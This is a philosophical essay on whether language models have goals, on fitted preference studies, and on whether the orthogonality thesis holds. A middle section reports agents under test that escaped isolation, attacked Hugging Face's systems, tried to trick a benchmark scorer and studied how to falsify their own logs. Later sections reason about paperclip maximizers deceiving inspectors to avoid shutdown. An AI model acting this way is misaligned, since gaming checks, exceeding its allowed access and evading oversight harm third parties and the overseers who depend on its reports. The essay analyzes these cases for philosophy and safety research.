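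Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), arguing that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from the observation that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. They rely on connections between mental capacities: someone who answers a question normally knows something, someone who knows something believes it, and someone who acts has an intention. To reach desires, the argument needs a similar connection between acting and wanting. A radical interpreter should object to the starting point, because "It answered the question", like "Karl signed a cheque", already interprets the behaviour. Cappelen and Dever insist that such descriptions are literally true, and we do use them without hesitation, but a critic who denies that the model intends anything can also deny that, strictly speaking, it answers.

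Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) are critics of this kind. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that a model's outputs have literal meaning only if the model has certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have the right ones. They disagree with an interpretationist mostly about the second premise. If a new name can't refer to anything without an intention behind it, the interpretationist can infer an intention from the fact that "blent" refers to a shape, while Hattiangadi and Schoubye can infer that "blent" refers to nothing because there is no intention behind it.

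Language models might have goals even if their words are strictly meaningless, just as the paperclip machine could have goals without ever speaking. Such a model might still reliably steer its conversations towards some result, and researchers can test whether any model is disposed to do so.

### Utilities fitted to choices

One popular method, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues used in *Utility Engineering* (2025), is to ask a language model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and then fit a utility function to its answers. The answers vary somewhat, so the method treats the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses outcome i over outcome j is then:

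P(i over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84 per cent of the time. Studies of this kind have found coherent preferences, including unintended ones, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether these preferences motivate models to do anything. They studied seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, and four types of outcome: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals of various species, and adopting various policies. They fitted one ranking for each model and type of outcome, 28 in all. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the models'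 further choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent in every case. Some of this accuracy may come from a simple preference for saving larger numbers, but the average for policies, which involved no lives to count, was still 92.1 per cent.

Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and Chinese-to-English translations. They presented each task as a competition and told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. Each model wrote one entry for an outcome in the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. A panel of three language models chose the better entry without being told what the sponsor had promised. Further comparisons varied other parts of the prompt.

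| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks highly | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do well | Does not | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The first result, from 8,400 pairs of entries, is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well improved their work, so they were not already doing their best. Larger differences in utility did not change this result, nor did letting the models reason before writing their essays.

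A defender of the fitted utilities could say that the models care about these outcomes but did not believe the sponsor would pay. But then it is puzzling that they wrote worse when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful. The defender might answer that training has taught models to respond badly to any mention of harmful causes, whether or not they believe it. This is possible, since Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid.

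Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences which seem misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern. This is true, but a model could act on a preference without trying harder at a writing task, for instance by giving biased advice. They cite a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did match their advice about donations and the requests they refused. Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the most advanced models. Still, an interpretationist needs attitudes that fit all of an agent's dispositions, and a ranking that predicts nearly all of a model's answers to one type of question may have little to do with its other behavior.

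*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares language models' stated preferences with their behavior in games. It uses only the last round of each game, when there are no later moves to plan for, so that poor planning can't explain a mismatch. Even there, predictions from the stated preferences differed from the observed results, most consistently in how much money the model got for itself.

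### Whether the preferences survive rewording

Predicting further answers in the same format does not show that a preference would survive a change of wording. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) addresses this by separating coherence about economic content from indifference to features that should not matter. Its method uses the scores that a model computes for the labels of the options before it chooses. If the labels A and B have scores of z(A) and z(B), the model chooses A with probability:

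P(A) = e^z(A) / (e^z(A) + e^z(B))

Economists use the same formula for people who usually but not always choose the option with the higher utility, so one can read the scores as utilities. In the study, models were coherent about economic content, much like textbook rational agents, but this coherence was clearly different from being unaffected by irrelevant features.

Suppose a model scores a bond and a share before choosing between them. The bond's content adds 0.5 to its score relative to the share, but whichever option is labelled A gets an extra 1. When the bond is option A, it leads by 1.5, and the model chooses it 82 per cent of the time. When it is option B, it trails by 0.5, and the model chooses it only 38 per cent of the time. Averaging the two differences in score recovers the 0.5 due to content, but this corrects only for features that the experimenter has thought to vary. An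 interpreter could instead say that the model wants bonds labelled A, but she would then be splitting outcomes as freely as in the case of Herb's Fiat shares.

The context of a choice can have large effects on what a model chooses. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), every model was more likely to choose a premium option when the prompt gave it a cue about pleasure instead of one about practical use, and on average the models were more than twice as likely to do so. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal purchase raised the rate by 248 per cent, while paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised it by 36 per cent. The smaller effect is arguably more troubling, because the money on a gift card buys the same things as the money in an account, whereas a person who says she wants a treat has told the assistant something about what she wants.

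People are also sensitive to wording and context. Tversky and Kahneman found that people chose differently between programs to fight an imaginary disease when the outcomes were described as deaths rather than lives saved. We don't conclude from this that people want nothing, and it would be equally hasty to conclude it about language models. But an interpreter who has questioned a model in only one format should not yet say what it wants, or how strongly.

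### The motives of the OpenAI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were doing tasks from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each had to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The motive that at first seemed obvious was to steal solutions to the benchmark, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* ascribed it to the agents.

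METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, came to a different conclusion in August after investigating with Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) argues that the agents' main motive was to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The investigators had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other.

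Some of this evidence favours the scorer account over the theft account. Well before the attack, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, so they had little need to steal flags. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they did not simply submit them. They might still have wanted to steal legitimate methods of solving the tasks, but many were already confident that their own task had no legitimate solution. Such an agent would have more use for information about what the scorer checked.

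The investigators also had AI agents classify the reasons that 100 of the attackers gave in their reasoning when they joined. One attacker could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
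| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all the agents had both of the leading motives, so the counts hardly distinguish between the two. When asked for each agent's primary motive, the AI analysts named the scorer for about 60 per cent of agents and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR says the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them.

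There are also reasons to doubt the classification. METR did not have time to check it in detail. The analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, as were about 5 per cent of the agents involved. They often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying, and METR warns that they may have given "an overly charitable picture" of its reasoning. A model's written reasoning also may not be the real cause of what it does. Chalmers cites work by Miles Turpin and colleagues suggesting that such reasoning often misstates why a model gave its answer. But here the agents' behaviour supports what they wrote. By 10 July, the day before the attack began in earnest, most of their messages concerned ways of tricking the scorer.

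METR could not run the most useful test because about 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an internal research model that it could not query. The test would have been to tell new copies that nobody would check how they had obtained the flag. If METR is right about the motive, most of them should then have submitted the flag and left Hugging Face alone.

Tricking the scorer and stealing solutions are both means to an end, so we cannot learn the agents' final goal by choosing between them. The agents were apparently not trying to do the task as set, because they knew their methods were outside its scope. They may have wanted a passing score for themselves, or passing scores for the whole group. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for others, which suggests they cared about the group. But several of them had already concluded they were likely to fail, so they had little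 to lose. One agent that still expected to pass prepared a risky experiment of this kind but abandoned it minutes before submitting, because it judged the danger to its own task too great. This is only one case, but choices like it could help us work out which of the two goals an agent has.

The agents also studied ways to falsify the records of their own actions. In the cases METR saw, their reasoning about this always concerned the automatic scorer, even though it looks like an attempt to hide from people. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

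### Learning from human writing

People usually write things because they want something. Frankish (2024) observes in *What are large language models doing* that we ask a question because we want to know something and believe that our hearer may know the answer. A model will predict human writing better if it learns how people's beliefs and desires affect what they write. Human psychology may therefore be a good guide to what the model will write. For example, it correctly predicted that cues about pleasure would make models choose premium options more often.

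But human training data also make a model's words weaker evidence about what it wants. Suppose a model writes that it would hate to see pandas die out. It would be about as likely to write this if it had only learned how people talk about pandas as it would if it wanted them to survive, so the ratio in the earlier calculation of odds would be close to 1. The same sentence from a machine that had never encountered human writing would be much better evidence. Emily Bender and colleagues, quoted in ACM Queue, warn that people tend to "impute meaning where there is none", and we may impute desires for the same reason.

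To find out whether a model has a human desire or only imitates people who have it, we need cases where the two would lead to different behaviour. In one such test, *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) told ChatGPT and Qwen models that people treat two currencies of equal value, Tanas and Tenits, differently. In one version, the only evidence of this was that people prefer 28 Tanas to 26 Tenits. Anyone would prefer the larger amount, so this gives no reason to think that people like Tanas better. A model that favoured Tanas after reading it would be copying the appearance of a preference.

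Zhou and Ackerman's results also suggest that the models are imitating people. A person who would much rather save a thousand lives than a few would probably try harder when a thousand lives were at stake, but the models did not. But calling a model a world-class essayist instead of a skilled one made its essay win 74.4 per cent of the time. A compliment rarely improves a person's writing that much. This result makes more sense if the model can imitate many kinds of writer and the prompt determines which kind it imitates.

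Models are also trained on more than human writing. Developers train many of them further by rewarding success at tasks, which could produce goals that are uncommon in human writing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face sometimes sounded very human. One, deciding whether to sacrifice its own run, mentioned its gut feeling and what fairness required. METR did not investigate how training had produced the agents' behaviour, but one might expect rewards for passing to produce their persistent pursuit of a passing score. A student who cheats in an exam usually wants the qualification for something else, such as a job. The agents had no job prospects to improve, and an interpreter who insists that they must have wanted the score for some more human purpose may be inventing that purpose.

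## What charity implies for the orthogonality thesis

Even if the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted a passing score for its own sake, that would be only one odd goal in a few systems. The orthogonality thesis covers nearly every goal at nearly every level of intelligence, including the goals of systems nobody has built.

### Bostrom's thesis and its qualifications

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which each point is a logically possible agent. An agent's final goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, to calculate digits of pi forever, or to maximize paperclips. He uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental reasoning, which is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

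Bostrom avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers think a rational agent must want sensible things. Derek Parfit, for example, describes a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, and would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain next Wednesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on this, because the man could still be superb at planning.

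The thesis says "more or less any" because Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also suggests that a goal may have to be integrated with an agent's decision processes to count as the agent's own. On this view, if a machine contains a file that describes paperclips but never consults it when choosing what to do, paperclips are not its goal. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* also excludes goals so complex that an agent would need, say, twenty years to check what its goal was. The thesis concerns only what is possible, and Bostrom notes that it may be hard in practice to give a system the goal we have in mind.

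The thesis is easiest to defend if Hume was right that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone, since an intelligent agent could then learn every truth about what is good without wanting any of it. But Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent's other desires might be strong enough to override any motivating beliefs, or the agent might be highly intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Someone might also build an "optimization process" that pursues a final goal but is so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to beliefs and desires.

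So Bostrom uses "final goal" more broadly than Lewis uses "basic desire". An interpretationist will ask what makes paperclips the goal of a process that has no desires. Armstrong answers informally that an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is among its goals. This definition is too broad as it stands, since a marble ends up at the bottom of a bowl wherever we release it. But it shows that defenders of the thesis often have behaviour in mind when they talk about goals.

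### The objection from interpretation

An interpretationist could argue against the thesis as follows.

1. An agent has a final goal if and only if the best interpretation of the agent assigns it that goal.
2. The best interpretation never assigns a final goal in which human beings can see no point.
3. Human beings can see no point in maximizing paperclips for its own sake.
4. So no agent has the final goal of maximizing paperclips.

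The orthogonality thesis is about "more or less any" goal, so one impossible goal would not refute it. But the same argument applies to counting sand and calculating digits of pi, and a great many of the goals we can describe are like these.

None of the premises is about intelligence, so if the argument works, a stupid agent can't have the paperclip goal either. Intelligence and goals might still be independent, with every possible goal compatible with any level of intelligence, but far fewer goals would be possible. Bostrom would lose both his examples and his warning that an AI's goals could be utterly unlike ours.

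Premise 1 is false if charity is only evidence about what an agent wants, but the premise doesn't require a full theory of what desires consist in. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), which asks whether artificial systems can have beliefs, also relies on a weaker thesis that leaves that question open. It uses the philosopher William Child's distinction between pure interpretationism and supplemented interpretationism, which adds a further condition. One reason to add one is that some pure versions might imply that thermometers have beliefs and desires. But a condition that excludes thermometers only limits which systems have goals, so the limit on which goals they can have must come from premise 2.

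Most versions of charity support only "rarely" in premise 2, not "never". For Lewis and Robert Williams, other considerations can outweigh the pointlessness of a goal, and Chalmers's preferred principle gives no reason at all against ascribing the paperclip goal.

Davidson comes closest to premise 2 when he says that genuine differences in basic values must come from ignorance or confusion. But his claim would rule out the goal of maximizing paperclips only for agents that are well informed and think clearly. It contradicts the orthogonality thesis more directly than premise 2 does, because it makes an agent's possible goals depend on something close to its intelligence. However, Davidson's argument for it concerns agents' judgements of what is good, not their desires.

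High intelligence also makes premise 2 harder to defend. If a machine keeps making clips after every buyer has disappeared, an interpreter who refuses to ascribe the paperclip goal can say that it wants money and hasn't noticed that the buyers are gone. But this is hard to believe if the machine also forecasts markets better than any human. The interpreter could instead ascribe a false belief that would never affect its forecasts, such as that each new clip delights someone in a galaxy that nobody can observe. But it isn't clear why ascribing a belief the machine has no evidence for is more charitable than ascribing a desire it has no reason for.

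Premise 3 is ambiguous. It could mean that we can't see what is good about maximizing paperclips, or that we can't understand how anything could come to want it. The first reading is plausible, but the second is not, because a history of design could explain the goal. If such a history can satisfy the principle of humanity, the principle excludes only goals whose origins we can't understand. To exclude goals merely because we can't see what is good about them, the objection needs a more demanding version of premise 2, and anyone defending that version would have to explain why an agent's goals must appeal to us.

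### Paperclips without the goal

Even if the objection succeeds, a system could still turn everything within reach into paperclips, whatever we call its goal. Yudkowsky gives this reply in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page for AI alignment researchers, to philosophers who define intelligence so that an intelligent agent must have reasonable ends. He argues that if a system can build Dyson spheres (structures that enclose a star to collect its energy), it doesn't matter for practical purposes whether it meets anyone's definition of "intelligent".

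In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung makes a similar point about morality. According to a strong form of moral internalism, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. This doesn't guarantee that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, would learn what is right and therefore do it. If it said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply only that it wasn't making a sincere moral judgement. Dung calls this "not comforting". Constitutive charity is no more comforting, since it too concerns how we should describe the system.

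Whether a system has goals still matters to people who worry about AI, because they use goals to predict what it will do. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains that many of these worries concern agents, roughly systems that have goals and beliefs and do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, for example, holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same means, such as staying in existence and keeping their goals. We expect a paperclip maximizer to deceive an inspector who might switch it off, because it would make fewer paperclips if it were switched off.

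A machine that copies itself and bends any wire it touches might also fill the world with paperclips, but we would have no reason to expect it to deceive the inspector. So anyone who predicts deception can't simply say that it doesn't matter what we call the goal. Their argument works only if ascribing a goal supports predictions about new situations.

Suppose we predict from the paperclip goal that the machine will bribe a supplier, hide a warehouse and deceive the inspector, and it does all three. For Dennett, reliable success of this kind is enough for the machine to have the goal, but for Lewis it is not quite enough, because a more reasonable interpretation might fit just as well. If that interpretation fits everything the machine would do, though, it also implies that the machine will deceive the inspector. Even if charity rules out ascribing the goal altogether, we can say that the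 machine behaves as if it wanted paperclips and make the same predictions. The arguments about risk therefore need the machine to have something that works like a goal, which need not be a desire that satisfies the principle of charity.

They also need evidence that the predictions will succeed, and there is none yet for a system that doesn't exist. Showing that a paperclip maximizer is possible doesn't show that anyone is likely to build one. Even a good record of predictions may fit several goals, such as making more clips and raising the number on the factory's counter. This uncertainty matters less for predictions about survival. A machine that wants a high number, or money, has just as much reason to avoid being switched off as one that wants clips, so replacing the paperclip goal with a more familiar one in our interpretation doesn't make the machine safer.

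### Petersen and the meaning of "paperclip"

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that a superintelligence is more likely to be ethical than Bostrom thinks. He begins by pointing out that the instruction "maximize paperclips" doesn't specify whether staples count, or whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or if there is no paper left for it to hold. Programmers couldn't answer every such question in advance, so the system would have to learn exactly what its goal was.

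It is hard to see how a system could learn a final goal. If it changes its goal for a reason, that reason seems to come from a deeper goal, which was its final goal all along. If it changes its goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen proposes that the system can look for the version of its goal that coheres best with everything else it believes and wants. He thinks coherence can guide its reasoning without being a further goal.

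Petersen then considers what coherence requires over time. Sharon Street developed Parfit's example into the story of Hortense, who books painful operations for Tuesdays to save money on anaesthetic. She knows that she will be horrified when Tuesday comes and will try to cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Bostrom would say that someone indifferent to future Tuesdays could still plan perfectly. Petersen replies that Hortense is in conflict with herself, and that we are reluctant to ascribe such deep incoherence to a single agent.

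Petersen extends the argument to other agents. He argues that because software can copy and divide itself, a superintelligence would see no sharp line between its own future selves and its descendants, and that it would also see none between itself and the people who designed it. It would therefore interpret its goal in light of theirs and conclude that it should make useful paperclips. The same reasoning would lead it to consider what everyone else wants, which Petersen thinks plausibly amounts to ethical reasoning. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

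Part of this argument depends on interpretation. Our reluctance to see Hortense as one agent is a kind of charity, but it concerns how many agents there are rather than which goals they can have. Street also describes someone who still feels pain on Tuesdays but is calmly indifferent to it. Petersen accepts that this person's preferences are coherent, because we can see him as always avoiding the distress that pain normally causes. Petersen thus replaces a gerrymandered goal with a natural one that fits equally well, as Lewis would. Neither move counts against a plain paperclip maximizer, which wants the same thing every day.

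The rest of the argument depends on a richer notion of intelligence that includes reasoning about what one's final goal should be. Its weakest step is the inference that a superintelligence that understands its designers' purposes will share them. It could work out that they wanted useful clips without wanting the same thing, just as a historian can work out what a general wanted. It might not need to settle what its goal is either, since a trained system will do something when it encounters a 20-nanometre clip, whether or not it has considered if the clip counts as a paperclip.

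Petersen accepts that his argument wouldn't apply to a goal that needs no learning, such as maximizing the number of clips of a certain alloy, shape and size. He is somewhat inclined to doubt that a superintelligence could have such a simple goal, because the means available to an agent may help determine what its goal is. He connects this in a footnote with his sympathy for Dennett's view of how to ascribe goals. Even if a superintelligence's goal had to be more complex, it would not necessarily be more benevolent.

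### Müller and Cannon on reflection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, rely on a richer notion of intelligence and hardly at all on interpretation. They examine an argument that AI could destroy humanity. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of our control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means general intelligence, the kind humans have, and in the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve any given goal.

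General intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a child may realize that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who fear such a program assume it could realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume this while denying that the program could also realize that some things are more important than winning at Go.

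Their objection allows an agent to start with a bizarre goal. They say that a person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and revise it, whereas according to the objection from interpretation, nobody could have had the goal at all.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals but would rarely change them. Suppose a paperclip maximizer wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its standard is how many paperclips each would produce. Switching would usually produce fewer, so it keeps its goal.

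A paperclip maximizer can sometimes have reason to change its goal. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the maximizer and its paperclips unless it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximizer then changes its goal for the sake of paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) explains that cases like this threaten only a strong version of the thesis, on which more or less any goal and level of intelligence are compatible in any given environment. They don't threaten a weak version, on which more or less any goal and level of intelligence are compatible in some environment. The objection from interpretation, if it worked, would refute both versions, because no environment would make the goal intelligible.

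The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip maximizer couldn't simply recognize that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, its final goal had never been to maximize paperclips, but to make paperclips until it found something worthier. But if we redescribe every such case this way, we can never observe an intelligent agent abandoning a final goal because it found a better one. Häggström admits that his answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible. An interpreter could do better by looking at what the machine did before it switched. If it had sought out arguments about what is worthwhile and avoided destroying things that might turn out to matter, she would have some reason to say that its goal had always been open to revision.

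Dung also distinguishes the ability to reason about morality from the motive to act on it. A superintelligence might write excellent papers on ethics and have no interest in acting on their conclusions. Müller and Cannon can reply that humans sometimes revise their goals and act accordingly. Dung suggests that the better comparison is with our basic drives for food and oxygen, which we don't revise, and adds that AI systems may differ from us.

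*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also relies on a richer notion of intelligence when it calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic for separating intelligence from values. It argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence involves values from the start. This may be true of organisms, but Bostrom expected evolved creatures to have such motives and was contrasting them with artificial minds. Dung points out that developers can train AI systems to become very good at maximizing more or less any reward function. Some systems trained to play video games have learned to circle endlessly, collecting points. Dung leaves open whether such varied rewards could also produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would have.

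### Making paperclips for money

Yudkowsky supports the orthogonality thesis by asking what we would do if an alien credibly offered us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. We could estimate how many paperclips a plan would produce and look for a better plan, and we would still remember to eat. He concludes that there could be an agent that makes paperclips without payment, because it wants paperclips. The strong form of his claim is that such an agent need not be complicated, inefficient or bad at reflecting on itself.

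Suppose for simplicity that a human worker cares only about money and values every extra million equally. Let E(n | π) be the expected number of paperclips if an agent follows plan π. Then:

- EU(π) for the worker = 1,000,000 × E(n | π)
- EU(π) for the maximizer = E(n | π)

Multiplying every score by a million doesn't change their order, so the worker and the maximizer rank all plans the same way. If the worker would do well to study metallurgy, win allies or stop bending wire for a year to build a better factory, so would the maximizer. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a paperclip maximizer would be too narrow-minded to be dangerous. As Müller and Cannon say, it must be able to consider much more than wire, but it can do so for the sake of paperclips.

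The argument does not by itself establish anything about final goals. The worker wants paperclips only as a means to money, which is easy to understand. An interpretationist can agree that we could make paperclips brilliantly for pay and still deny that anything could want them for their own sake. Armstrong's version of the argument has the same gap. He claims that anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must say there is some goal a highly motivated human society could not achieve. An interpretationist can deny the thesis without saying this, because she can hold that the society's final goal would be the reward.

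We can close the gap by supposing that the alien stops paying, in which case the worker goes home but the maximizer carries on. If fit comes first, this difference in their dispositions is a strong reason to say that only the maximizer wants paperclips for their own sake. The reason is stronger if the maximizer has what Armstrong calls a prescriptive utility function, which programmers have written into it and which it uses to choose its actions. We could then replace "paperclips" with "staples" in the program and watch its plans change. Such a function would also satisfy Bostrom's suggestion that a goal may need to be integrated with an agent's decision processes. Only someone who accepts an absolute ban on pointless goals could still deny that the maximizer has this one, and Yudkowsky's argument gives such a person no reason to change their mind.

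### Which claims charity limits

Charity doesn't limit one of the three claims about possible goals, that every utility function satisfies the axioms of decision theory. Broome's restrictions on which outcomes count as different might limit it, but they would still allow a function that counts paperclips.

Computational difficulty limits what somebody could build, but charity doesn't. Yudkowsky gives the example of trying to make a hash of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible. We couldn't work out how to do this, however much aliens offered to pay us.

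The remaining claim is that every utility function could be some agent's. Which version of charity we adopt determines how much, if at all, it limits this claim, and whether the limit has anything to do with intelligence.

| Version of charity | Utility functions that no agent could have | Does the agent's intelligence matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Charity as evidence only | None | No |
| Charity about beliefs, or validity of central inferences | None because of what they value | No |
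| Charity about values, if common ground is enough | Any that would leave no common ground with us | No |
| Charity about values, if all differences must come from ignorance or confusion | Any that conflict with our basic values, but only for well-informed and clear-headed agents | Yes |
| Lewis's charity (1974) | Any that never make enough sense of behaviour to outweigh their strangeness | Not directly |
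| Humanity, if a history of design can make a goal intelligible | Very few | No |
| Lewis's humanity (from 1983) | Any that always have a more reasonable rival that fits equally well | Only in so far as intelligent behaviour leaves fewer rivals |
| Substantive rationality | Any that always have a rival that makes the agent more rational overall | Possibly, since false beliefs are harder to ascribe to an intelligent agent |
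| An absolute ban on pointless goals | Any in which humans can see no point | No |

Lewis's later version may exclude very many utility functions. We can alter almost any function in ways that would never affect what an agent did, as bubble interpretations do, and Lewis's principles rule out the less reasonable alterations. But they rule out a function only if another fits the agent's actual and possible behaviour just as well, so excluding it makes no difference to what the agent would do.
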